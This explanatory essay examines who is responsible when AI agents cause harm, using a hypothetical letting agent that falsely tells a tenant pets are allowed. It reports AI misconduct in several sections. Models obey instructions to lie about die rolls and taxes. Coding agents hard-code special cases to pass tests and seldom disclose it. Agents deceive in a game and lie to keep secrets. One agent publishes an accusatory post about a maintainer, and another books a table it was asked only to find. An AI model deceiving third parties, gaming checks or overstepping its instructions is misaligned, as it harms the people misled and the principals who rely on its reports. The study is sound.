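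The provider's records could also show how the error arose. The subagent's prompt may have contained the rent and the floor plan but nothing about pets, and the model made up an answer. Or the model may have copied the claim from an old advertisement, or Mara's own notes may have contained the mistake. The token would look the same in each case, although Mara's part in the error would differ. If the provider had deleted its records, Tomas would still know whom to complain to but might never learn why he was misled.

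With weaker credentials, he might find out less. If the letting platform ran all its customers' agents on one shared key, the message alone would identify only the platform, which would have to work out from its own records whose agent had sent it. If the subagent belonged to an outside company that used no credentials, even the platform might not be able to tell where the sentence came from.

The records also identify the instance that made the statement, but nobody can deter an instance that has ended. Mara's letting agent is still looking for tenants, so requiring it to check facts about the flat with her would make another false statement less likely. If the fault lies in the model, the developer could retrain it, but that would also change Tomas's agent, which made no false statement.

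## The argument that no one is responsible

Tomas knows the statement about pets came from Mara's side, and he may know which instance wrote it, but he could still wonder whether anybody deserves blame. Mara never saw the message, no engineer wrote it, and the subagent was a program that has since ended. Some philosophers think cases like this leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although no one meets the conditions for blame.

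### What "responsible" can mean

**Causal responsibility** means only that someone or something brought about an event. The subagent caused Tomas's false belief the way a storm causes a flood.

**Blameworthiness** means deserving resentment or reproach for a wrong. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) sets out two conditions for it that most philosophers accept. The person must have had some control over whether the event happened, and must have known, or at least should have known, that it could happen.

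**Answerability** means owing other people an explanation. A surgeon whose patient dies during an operation owes the family an account of what happened, even if she did nothing wrong.

**A duty to repair** means owing a remedy, such as an apology or compensation. A guest who trips on a loose carpet and breaks a vase should at least offer to replace it.

The argument for a responsibility gap is about blame. Even if it succeeds, somebody may still owe Tomas an explanation or a remedy.

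### The argument step by step

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The paper begins with ordinary objects, where responsibility depends on control. If someone burns down their house while using a candle normally, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

Matthias then imagined a Mars rover that learns which kinds of ground are hard to cross and steers accordingly. If the rover drives into a hole, it does so without a command from the operator. The programmer can argue that the learning method was sound and that the rover acted on what it had learned after landing.

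Robert Sparrow's *Killer robots* (2007) applies similar reasoning to weapons. In its example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers putting the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine on trial instead, and concludes that none of them could fairly be held responsible.

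For an agent like Mara's, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, that it could happen.
2. The principal lacked this control and knowledge.
3. So did the developer and the provider.
4. The agent itself cannot deserve blame.
5. Yet the harm calls for blame.

If all five premises are true, the harm warrants blame, but nobody can fairly be blamed for it. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which seemed unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with this gap. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

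Few critics deny that blame requires some control and knowledge, but they disagree about how much. Goetze contrasts two accounts of when a person "should have known". Michael Zimmerman thinks ignorance excuses people unless it resulted from something they did earlier while knowing it was wrong. George Sher thinks people can also deserve blame when their ignorance comes from their own attitudes and habits. If Mara forgot to mention her building's ban on pets because she rarely thinks about what tenants need, Sher could blame her, but Zimmerman probably could not. A standard as strict as Zimmerman's also excuses many careless people in cases that don't involve machines, so the gaps in responsibility it produces have little to do with AI.

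### Choosing to delegate as a form of control

Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), denies that unpredictability removes responsibility. Someone who switches on a device they know is dangerous is responsible for the harm it does, even if its movements depend on a random process and they could not have predicted that harm. Nyholm argues that a gap in responsibility could arise only if a machine acted independently of people, and that self-driving cars and military robots do not act this way. A car gets its destination from the passenger and its rules from designers and lawmakers, and people can stop or update it.

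Nyholm compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started and supervised the robbery and so is responsible for it. Kropp and Renner make a similar point in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, where they note that a hospital robot acts only together with the people who deploy and maintain it.

Even if a program cannot really collaborate because it cannot share a goal with anyone, that does little to support the claim that no one is responsible for what it does. The program would then be a tool rather than a partner, and people are normally responsible for the tools they choose to use.

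A more important difference between the bank robbery and Mara's case is that the adult wanted to rob the bank, whereas Mara wanted a tenant and never asked for a false statement. The random device is a closer match, but its owner knows it is dangerous. Choosing to delegate therefore seems to make Mara responsible for the risks she knew about, or should have known about, at the time, but it does not make her blameworthy for everything that followed.

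Sparrow considered a similar reply, that an officer who sends out an autonomous weapon may accept the risk that it will attack the wrong target, just as an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails once the weapon selects its own targets, because the officer did not choose them. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but understand too little to deserve blame, and whose commanders don't fully control them.

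The disagreement is about whether the person in charge is still responsible when somebody or something else makes the choice. When a human assistant lies on his own initiative, much of the blame moves from his employer to him, because he could have refused. A child or a program cannot take on blame in this way, so there is less reason to think that its choice relieves the person who sent it of responsibility. Most people would surely condemn the commander of a child army more harshly than the commander of an adult one. Sparrow could answer that they condemn the commander for using children and not for each killing. But using children is wrong in large part because of the risk of such killings.

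### The moral crumple zone

If choosing to delegate always counted as enough control, users could take blame that belongs to others. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

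Nyholm contrasts how Google and Tesla responded to two crashes in 2016. When one of Google's self-driving test cars hit a bus, Google admitted that it bore "some responsibility". When a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that the car's sensors had missed, killing the man inside, Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm accepts Tesla's model where the driver supervises the car and would take over if necessary. But if accidents are very rare, it may be unfair to expect anyone to stay alert enough to prevent one.

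To decide who is responsible, Nyholm would ask who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe what it does, and who broadly understands how it works. Mara can stop her agent, and it follows her preferences about rent. But the provider is better able to monitor what subagents write and understands much better than she does why they sometimes make things up.

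Asking Mara to approve every message might do little to change this. If she had to click "approve" 200 times in an evening, she would formally control what was sent but have little chance of noticing one false sentence. *Why I Wrote From Assistants to Agents* (2026) makes the related point that responsibility depends on how people and institutions set up delegation and oversight, so looking only at the machine or the user is not enough.

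### What developers and providers can foresee

Programmers used to write every line of a program and could find and fix each mistake. Matthias points out that a neural network contains no readable list of what it has learned, and that a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. He was most concerned about machines that keep learning while in use. Mara's agent may not do this, since it can store new notes without changing the model.

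*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that responsibility gaps can arise even when a system does not learn. A system may be too opaque for anyone to understand, or involve so many people and companies that none of them could have foreseen the harm. Large bureaucracies had this second problem, known as the "problem of many hands", long before AI.

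A developer can't predict which false statements an agent will make, but can predict that it will make some. Matthias dismissed this kind of statistical knowledge, arguing that even if 97% of lifts run almost perfectly, any one of them could still make an error. That is true, but people can be negligent without knowing whom they will harm. A pharmacist who knows that one bottle in a thousand is mislabelled can't tell which customer will fall ill, but is still at fault for selling the bottles unchecked.

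*The risks of autonomous machines* takes a similar view and denies that there are responsibility gaps. It argues that autonomous machines should pose no more than a morally acceptable level of risk, and that no one may be to blame for some of the harms they cause. Where blame is appropriate, it belongs indirectly to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators.

Sparrow thinks a manufacturer that discloses a weapon's limitations passes responsibility to the people who decide to use it. This is reasonable when the buyer is an army with its own engineers, but much less reasonable for Mara if the only warning was in terms of service that hardly anyone reads.

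There may therefore be too many responsible people rather than too few. *AI and Responsibility* calls this "responsibility abundance" and argues that the real difficulty is dealing with it in practice. If Mara, the provider and the developer all blamed each other, this would be little comfort to Tomas. But there would still be responsibility to divide among them, which there would not be if there were a responsibility gap.

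Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, suggests using promise theory to trace responsibility through such a chain. The theory models a system as independent parts that can each make promises only about their own behaviour. Under Burgess's Downstream Principle, whoever receives something is responsible for deciding whether to accept it. For example, a model may produce a false sentence, but the software around the model does not have to send it. Burgess assigns ultimate responsibility for an agent to its owner.

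This method is good at finding every point where someone could have stopped the sentence. But Tomas is downstream of Mara's agent, so the principle, taken literally, would make him responsible for believing it. Burgess avoids this result by letting blame shift towards people who ran their agents negligently. That seems right, but it relies on the ordinary idea of negligence, because tracing promises can only show who could have refused the sentence, not who should have.

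### Whether the agent could take the blame

Sparrow argues that it makes sense to blame something only if people could punish it, and that punishment requires real suffering. Banning a robot from playing chess online, for example, would not make a victim's family feel that justice had been done. Nyholm argues that a responsible agent must be able to understand criticism and then defend its conduct or change it, which a self-driving car cannot do. Nyholm's argument is weaker for agents built on language models, since Mara's agent could discuss the false statement at length and would probably write an adequate apology.

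Adam Schiavi, an intensive-care doctor and bioethicist, argues in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026) that such an apology would be empty. His main example is Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib and who rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The person responsible for the agent later contacted him anonymously and said it had acted on its own with little oversight. Schiavi uses the term "responsibility laundering" for excuses of the form "It wasn't me, the agent did it", and fears that giving AI systems legal personhood would make such excuses official.

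The argument draws on the idea of "moral residue" in medical ethics. A doctor may make the best decision available and still have something to take responsibility for afterwards, because no option met every obligation. An AI agent can generate reasons and simulate regret, but in Schiavi's view it cannot truly bear a sanction, repair the damage, apologise or ask forgiveness. Schiavi therefore holds that a named person should answer for what it does.

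The claim about repair is too strong. An agent with access to a bank account could refund Tomas's removal costs, and Leibo and colleagues want authorities to be able to sanction an AI system directly if nobody can identify its owner. The claim about apology is more convincing. Someone who apologises sincerely regrets their own act and intends to behave differently. The subagent no longer exists, and a new instance that apologised would be expressing regret for something it had not done. An agent with lasting memories and stable goals might come closer, so the objection works better against blaming today's short-lived agents than against blaming any possible AI.

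In *Fictionalism about Agentic AI* (2025), Fisher proposes a compromise in which people treat an AI agent as a fictional individual whose story its developers write. Children do something similar when they pretend that the living-room floor is lava and jump from cushion to cushion, knowing that it isn't. The agent can be responsible within the fiction but not in reality. If everyone understood this, they would be less likely to trust an agent like an oracle, and the fiction could also specify when a human is responsible instead. In Fisher's example, if a patient got the wrong drug because a psychiatrist relied on an AI agent's advice, the psychiatrist and the health system would take responsibility for their "fictional provider".

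But in that example real people bear the responsibility, and they could do so without any fiction. If the fiction made only the agent responsible, the patient would have nobody to hold to account, and developers would have an obvious motive to write it that way. Fisher says the pretence must not deceive users, but leaves designers and regulators to work out how anyone would hold a fictional individual to account.

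### Whether every harm calls for blame

Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician loses a remote-controlled rover because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, society blames no one and shares the cost. The argument for a responsibility gap therefore needs a reason to treat harm caused by an AI agent differently.

Sparrow offers such a reason in the case of war. He argues that killing enemies without anyone being responsible treats them like vermin, and that the families of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why their relatives died. This demand is powerful, but part of it is for answerability. Someone could accept responsibility for a death and explain it to the family without having been at fault.

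John Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm caused by a robot but have no suitable target. This wish is understandable, but it does not prove that anyone deserves punishment, and it may lead people to look for a scapegoat.

Danaher has also argued that some responsibility gaps may be worth having. Some choices are tragic, such as deciding which of two patients gets the last ventilator. Whoever decides has to live with having let someone down, and leaving the choice to a machine might spare people that burden. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, also takes the optimistic view that gaps exist but need not be a problem. *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* replies that a gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody.

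That reply depends heavily on what the word "gap" implies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise the more practical concern that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to be careful, and that their victims are less likely to be compensated. Danaher's argument works best where every option is bad, but the question about pets had a right answer that somebody could have looked up.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

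The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. People should not blame him, but they would think badly of him if he shrugged and drove on. Kiener (2025) starts from a "Lorry Driver Paradox" and defends "strict moral answerability", the idea that someone can owe others an answer for a harm without being at fault. Kiener also suggests that people may be able to take on responsibility by an act of will, much as they give permission by consenting.

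Nobody becomes guilty just by saying "blame me", but such an act would let Mara tell Tomas that the statement came from her side and that she will answer for it. The person behind the agent that attacked Shambaugh did only part of this, giving an explanation but not their name.

If taking responsibility is optional, a gap remains whenever nobody volunteers. Goetze argues that computing professionals have a duty to take responsibility for harm their systems cause, even if they are not blameworthy. The duty comes from "moral entanglement", a special connection between a person's agency and what someone or something else does. Parents often recognise a similar duty when their small child breaks a neighbour's window. Goetze prefers this to a new legal or professional code because it builds on existing norms, though these are vague. The vagueness matters when hundreds of engineers have worked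 on a model, because each has only a slight connection to a message about one flat. The duty seems clearer for the company as a whole, and for Mara, who sent the agent.

Blame is also only one of the things that may be missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps, which could all arise when agents handle housing:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | The statement is false although everyone took reasonable care |
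| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to each other | Mara cannot tell Tomas why her agent said that pets were allowed |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A council's agent rejects a housing application and no official knows why |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to fulfil it | The provider's engineers care only about how fast agents close deals |

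Different gaps need different remedies, so Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject any purely technical or legal fix. Better records might help Mara explain the error, but they would not change the engineers' priorities. The threat of blame might change those priorities, but it would not give Tomas an explanation. The gap in active responsibility would be especially worrying if delegation makes people less honest, as some experiments suggest. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole system, including the people in it, to fit the relevant human reasons and abilities.

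### Which premise fails for the statement about pets

Which premise fails depends on how the error arose. If Mara wrote in her notes that pets were allowed without ever having read the building's rules, she should have known better. The premise that the principal lacked control and knowledge is then false, and she deserves some blame, though probably not much.

Suppose instead that the subagent had no information about pets and the model made up an answer. Mara may have had no reason to expect this, but the provider did, because language models are well known to invent facts. The provider could have restricted the subagent to facts that Mara had supplied, or made it ask her about anything else. Here, the premise that the developer and the provider lacked control and knowledge is false. Mara would share the blame if she had already caught her agent inventing facts and kept using it in the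 same way.

Now suppose that the provider had added these safeguards, tested them well and clearly warned Mara of the remaining risk, and that she had checked her notes, but a rare error still got through. Nobody would deserve blame, but it is hard to see why the error would call for any. Tomas would have had bad luck, like someone misled by a misprint in a carefully proofread timetable. The premise that the harm calls for blame is therefore false in this case.

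The argument is harder to dismiss in Sparrow's case, because killing prisoners seems to call for blame even if everyone was careful. But an army that sends out a weapon capable of deciding to kill prisoners has not taken much care. A real responsibility gap seems more likely with an agent that nobody could supervise or stop, and Nyholm accepts that one could arise in that case.

Even if the error was nobody's fault, Tomas can reasonably expect Mara to explain what happened, say she is sorry and help him find somewhere that takes dogs. Whether she or the provider must also pay him is a legal question, and the law sometimes requires people to pay for harm that was not their fault.

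## How delegating changes people's honesty

The previous section mostly assumed that Mara wanted a tenant and never asked for a lie. But delegating may change what people ask for. Someone who would never lie to Tomas in person by saying the building allows pets might still tell an agent to say whatever gets the flat let by Friday.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how delegating affects honesty. Participants could earn a little extra money by lying, either themselves or through an agent.

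### Die rolls reported through a machine

The first experiments used a die-roll task that has appeared in hundreds of studies of cheating. A participant sees a die roll on a screen, reports the number, and earns one US cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on up to six cents. Every participant saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so reporting honestly earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

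In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it. The machine was a simple program, not a language model. Some of those who used it wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". Others trained it by choosing one of three sets of example reports: one accurate, one sometimes exaggerated and one always six. The rest set a dial with seven positions.

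| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| By writing explicit rules | Every rule gave the true number | About 75% |
| By choosing training data | Choosing the accurate examples | About 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | Choosing "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people decide whether to delegate. About half of those with the choice delegated, and their results were almost identical.

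Participants who set the dial even one notch away from full accuracy counted as partial cheats, so the 85% figure includes people who may not have tried to get as much as they could. The main findings still held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories, and when they gave the ends of the dial different labels.

### Profiting without stating the lie

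Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest or having others see them that way. A participant who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie. One who turns the dial to "maximize profit" states only the goal, and the program infers that it should report high numbers.

Businesses can give this kind of instruction too. The researchers mention ride-hailing algorithms that were set to maximise profit and prompted drivers to relocate to create artificial surge prices. Mara would be doing something similar if she told her agent to let the flat quickly without saying how.

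This explains why the dial produced more cheating than the rules, but not why honesty fell from 95% to 75% among people who had to write every lie down. The researchers had not expected that drop. People may find it easier to write a dishonest rule in advance than to look at a two and report a six, or they may find it easier to lie when something else makes the false report.

### Written instructions to people and to language models

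Most people now instruct AI agents in ordinary sentences, as they would a human assistant, so the third study had 390 principals write instructions for both a human agent and a machine. They also reported die rolls themselves. The principals said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating. That is close to the rate among people who wrote explicit rules and far below the rate among people who used the dial. The principals did not reliably ask machines to cheat more than humans.

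The agents differed much more. The researchers gave the instructions to language models and to 975 other people, who could earn a bonus by reporting what the principal wanted. When told to be honest, both people and models almost always complied. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%, but about half of the people refused despite the bonus. GPT-4 also complied with full-cheating instructions that principals had written for humans, so the wording does not explain the difference.

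A fourth study replaced the die roll with a tax declaration. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Here principals did ask for slightly more cheating from machines than from human agents. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%. The models complied with about 60% of requests for full cheating, fewer than in the die-roll task. Human agents complied with about 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks.

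Machines can increase cheating even if people ask them to cheat no more often than they ask each other. The 390 principals in the die-roll task wrote 55 requests to machines for full cheating. A model that complied with 98% of these requests would carry out 54, while human agents who complied with 40% would carry out 22.

The researchers also tried to stop the models from cheating with three warnings. They used a reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting the die roll is dishonest, and a prohibition on misreporting. They put each warning either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating in the die-roll task whichever warning it received. The other three models mostly continued unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's message.

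Relying on specific prohibitions is difficult because nobody can write one for every possible lie, and a user who wants to cheat will not add any. It may be more practical for a specialised service such as a letting platform, which could add a ban on misdescribing flats to every message that its customers send to their agents.

### Whether newer models still comply

All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are weak evidence of how the agents people use in late 2026 behave. Recent tests use other tasks, and their results vary greatly.

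*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 model versions on coding tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating, usually by writing a special case into the code. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, cheated in all 60 of its attempts. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, cheated in 80% of its attempts. Claude Opus 5, released in July, cheated in one of 60, and three Claude models from September and October never cheated.

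The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that delegation will increase dishonesty because current AI systems tend to go along with what users want. The coding results suggest that this tendency could change within months if developers train against it.

But a model that behaves well at one task may not behave well at another. *Four Bridges* (2026) tested models in a game in which some agents know that one room is deadly. Claude Opus 5 had a deception rate of 100%, mostly because it proposed the deadly room to another agent, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rate was 6%. A game may invite bluffing in a way that ordinary work does not. Even so, a buyer could not infer from the coding results that Opus 5 would be honest with third parties.

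Asking a model what it would do is not enough to tell how it will behave. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared models' stated willingness to take shortcuts with their actual cheating on coding tasks and found only a weak relationship, though it covered only five models. When the models cheated, they clearly explained the problem to the user in only 27% of episodes.

These tests do not measure whether a model obeys a principal who wants it to lie. *Trilemma* (2026) comes closer, because its agents act for employees in a simulated workplace. Across seven models, 38% of agents avoided deception when they had no instruction about confidentiality, but only about 20% did when they had to keep something confidential. If Mara told such an agent to keep her minimum rent secret, it might lie to Tomas even though she had not asked it to lie.

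### Sending another person to do it

People delegated unpleasant work to other people long before they had AI agents. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. A principal can get this result without asking an agent to be selfish, by hiring one who already is.

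Köbis and colleagues found something similar in a supplementary experiment, where principals chose agents after seeing the agents' past die-roll reports. The principals preferred dishonest agents, both human and machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

Delegating can also protect the principal from other people's anger. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested this with groups of four students who had 20 points to divide. The first player could either give everyone five points or keep nine, give the second player nine and give the other two one each. The first player could also let the second player choose between these splits. One of the two players who stood to lose could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

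When the second player made the unfair choice, punishers mainly punished that player and hardly punished the first player. First players seem to have expected this, since they delegated three times as often when punishment was possible. In a version with ten rounds, punishers did not become harsher towards first players who delegated, and delegation became more common.

The researchers also let some first players delegate to a computerised die, which chose the unfair split 40% of the time. Delegating to the die shifted some of the blame, but less than delegating to a person did. The best predictor of punishment was how much each player's action had raised the probability of the unfair result.

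If people judge AI agents in the same way, a principal should find it harder to avoid blame by delegating to a machine than to a person. An instruction to cheat almost guarantees cheating when the agent complies 98% of the time, but the outcome is much less certain when the agent may refuse. But Bartling and Fischbacher did not test AI agents, and an agent that writes fluent messages may attract more blame than a die.

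### What people expect of an agent

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (*Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, 2026), Niszczota and Antoniou asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to judge language models that acted for someone. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, which encouraged them to report what they thought most people would accept.

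In one experiment, a person or a model acting for that person divided £10 with a recipient, who had to accept the split. Participants rated an equal split the most appropriate in both cases. But they rated eight of the 11 possible splits, including the equal one, as less appropriate when the model made them. The gap was largest when the recipient got £4, at about 0.2 on a scale from -1 to 1.

In the other experiment, the recipient could reject the offer and leave both sides with nothing. Participants thought it no more appropriate to reject a stingy offer from a model than the same offer from a person. They found it more appropriate to reject an overly generous offer if it came from a model rather than a person, perhaps because a model that gives away too much is failing its principal. They did not object to a model rejecting offers on someone's behalf.

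People therefore seem to hold a machine that imposes a split to a slightly stricter standard, but not to think its principal deserves extra punishment. The study was about fairness, though, and people may judge lies differently. It also measured ratings, which can differ from what people do when their own money is at stake.

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three and labelled some of them "AI", although all were human. In mixed groups, players with that label earned about 18% less per round. The gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as a delegate for a human. Even an honest principal may therefore get worse terms by sending an AI agent.

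### What this means for responsibility

The argument that no one is responsible holds only if the people who delegate lack control and knowledge, and people who give vague instructions may have both. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group how a machine would behave after training on each set of examples, the most common answers were correct. Someone who picks the dishonest examples can usually foresee dishonest reports, so it is a poor excuse that they never stated the lie themselves.

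The designers of the interface share the responsibility. In the experiments, changing how people gave instructions cut the share of participants who were honest from 75% to 15%. A provider that offers Mara a button marked "let it fast, whatever it takes" can expect some customers to use it as participants used the dial. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance, and always letting people do the task themselves if they choose. After trying both options, 74% of participants in the studies with written instructions said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

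Replacing human agents with AI also removes people who might have refused to lie. The law-following agents that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would restore this check only for lies that break the law.

The die-roll task predicts some behaviour outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, so it is good evidence that the way people delegate affects their honesty. But it cannot show how often people would use agents to deceive someone like Tomas, because the percentages may be different in the housing market. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying, no identifiable person lost anything, and nobody could complain afterwards. Mara would gain far more from a false statement, but she would also have to deal with an angry tenant who had it in writing.

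The participants also knew what every die had shown, so when a report was false, somebody had normally asked for it. Mara's subagent may have invented its answer about pets without being asked to. The experiments measure how often principals want a lie, so their figures would not include cases where an honest principal's agent makes one up.

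## Who pays for the harm under present law

When an honest principal's agent makes something up, the principal sometimes bears the cost. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) describes an investor who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. The assistant booked a table instead, leaving him with a $200 cancellation fee. The cost can also fall on a third party. Suppose Tomas moves in with his dog, the building's manager makes him leave, and he spends 1,200 euros on two moves and 800 on temporary lodging.

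To get his 2,000 euros back, Tomas could argue that Mara is legally responsible for her agent's wrong, that she or the provider was careless, or that the agent was a defective product. Contract terms may then move the loss to someone else. The details vary between countries, and much of the writing on AI agents is about American law.

### Vicarious liability

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for a wrong that someone else committed while acting for them. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the employer has to compensate the cyclist, even if it chose the driver carefully. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that in American law the employer is liable only if the worker was acting within the bounds of the job and the employer had enough control over the work. A client is not normally vicariously liable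 for an independent contractor, such as a removal firm.

Under the Restatement's wider rule for false statements, a principal can be liable for what an agent says with apparent authority, whether or not the agent is an employee. Mara put her agent in charge of describing the flat, so this rule would help Tomas if the agent were human.

Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the agent. A program has no legal duties to break, so strictly speaking Mara has nothing to be vicariously liable for. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether a human letting agent who sent the same message would have committed a wrong. It could also treat the words as Mara's own, much as the tribunal in Moffatt's case treated the chatbot's words as the airline's. But many legal wrongs also depend on a state of mind, which treating the words as Mara's would not supply.

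### Wrongs that depend on knowledge or intention

To prove deceit, for example, Tomas would have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. The subagent probably has no knowledge in the legal sense. Mara may know that her building bans pets, but she does not know that anyone has told Tomas otherwise.

In the English case *Cornfoot v Fowke* (1840), a man thinking of renting a furnished house asked the owner's agent whether there was anything objectionable about it, and the agent said there was not. The house next door was a brothel, which the owner knew and the agent did not. Most of the judges found no fraud, because the agent believed what he said and the owner had not told him to say it. Later English courts also refused to find fraud by combining one person's knowledge with another person's words. Such cases could become common with AI agents,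 since a subagent often works from a prompt that leaves out most of what its principal knows.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin point out that if liability depends on intention, people could escape liability by using software, which has no intentions. They would therefore rely on objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. The law already has several of these: it sometimes presumes that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their acts, often requires reasonable care, and sometimes imposes strict liability, which does not depend on fault. Because a program cannot pay, Ayres and Balkin would apply these standards to the people who design, deploy and use it, and require them to take reasonable steps to reduce its risks.

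Defamation is one of Ayres and Balkin's examples. In the United States, a public figure who sues over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about the truth. This rule protects people who might otherwise be too afraid of being sued to discuss public issues. A program cannot be frightened, so Ayres and Balkin would compare a chatbot that defames someone to a badly designed product rather than to a careless journalist. Their argument is weaker when an agent passes on its user's own opinions, because the user can still be frightened into silence.

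Objective standards suit compensation better than punishment. It seems fair for Mara to refund a tenant her side misled, but a conviction for fraud implies that she was dishonest. The proposal also does not specify what the agent should be compared with. A careful human letting agent who did not know whether pets were allowed would ask the owner. A typical AI agent might sometimes make up an answer, and if typical agents set the standard, the whole industry could lower it together. The human standard is better for Tomas, who loses the same amount either way.

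California has adopted a small part of this approach. Its statute AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, as PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports. Companies and individual users who developed, modified or used an AI system may no longer defend a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not by itself make anyone liable. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that someone else was partly at fault. In California, Mara could not defend herself by arguing that her agent acted autonomously, but she could argue that she had no reason to expect it to make a false statement.

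According to Vogel, a federal proposal by Senators Hawley and Murphy would extend anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage. Liability would depend on the state of mind of the people involved.

### Negligence in choosing or supervising an agent

Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care. Gabison and Xian describe two forms that apply to principals. **Negligent selection** means engaging an agent without reasonable checks, and **negligent supervision** means failing to monitor or control it reasonably. In both cases, the principal pays only if the failure harmed somebody.

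Mara cannot test an AI agent the way its developer can, so a court could expect little more of her than to read a few reviews and set sensible permissions. The provider would find its conduct harder to defend if it had left out safeguards against invented answers.

It is hard to say how much supervision is reasonable. Vogel cites a public record of 59 incidents involving agents since July 2025, kept by the security firm Manifold. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11. If companies with security staff miss such incidents for months, Mara was probably not careless to miss one sentence about pets. But the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, whose analysis PYMNTS summarises, warns that care that counts as reasonable today may look negligent once the industry settles on standards.

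Tomas faces another obstacle because he lost only money. In many countries, negligence law compensates people for injuries and damaged property much more readily than for purely financial losses. Careless statements can be an exception, but usually only if the speaker took on some responsibility towards the listener. Mara's side arguably did so by answering his question. The provider never dealt with Tomas, so he may have no claim against it even if it was careless.

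### Defective products

Product liability lets an injured person claim against a manufacturer, and often against others in the supply chain, without having a contract with them. Under American law, a product can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. Liability is often strict, but in design cases courts may ask whether a safer design was available, which comes close to asking whether the manufacturer took reasonable care.

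It is unclear under American law whether an AI agent is a product. Gabison and Xian argue that software has features of both products and services, and that agents become more like services as they grow more autonomous. They suggest that negligence combined with vicarious liability may then fit better. Other scholars they cite prefer strict liability because users cannot see or fix the defects in an opaque system. According to PYMNTS, Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI on a product-liability theory.

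The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. It can also cover an older agent if the provider substantially modifies the agent with an update.

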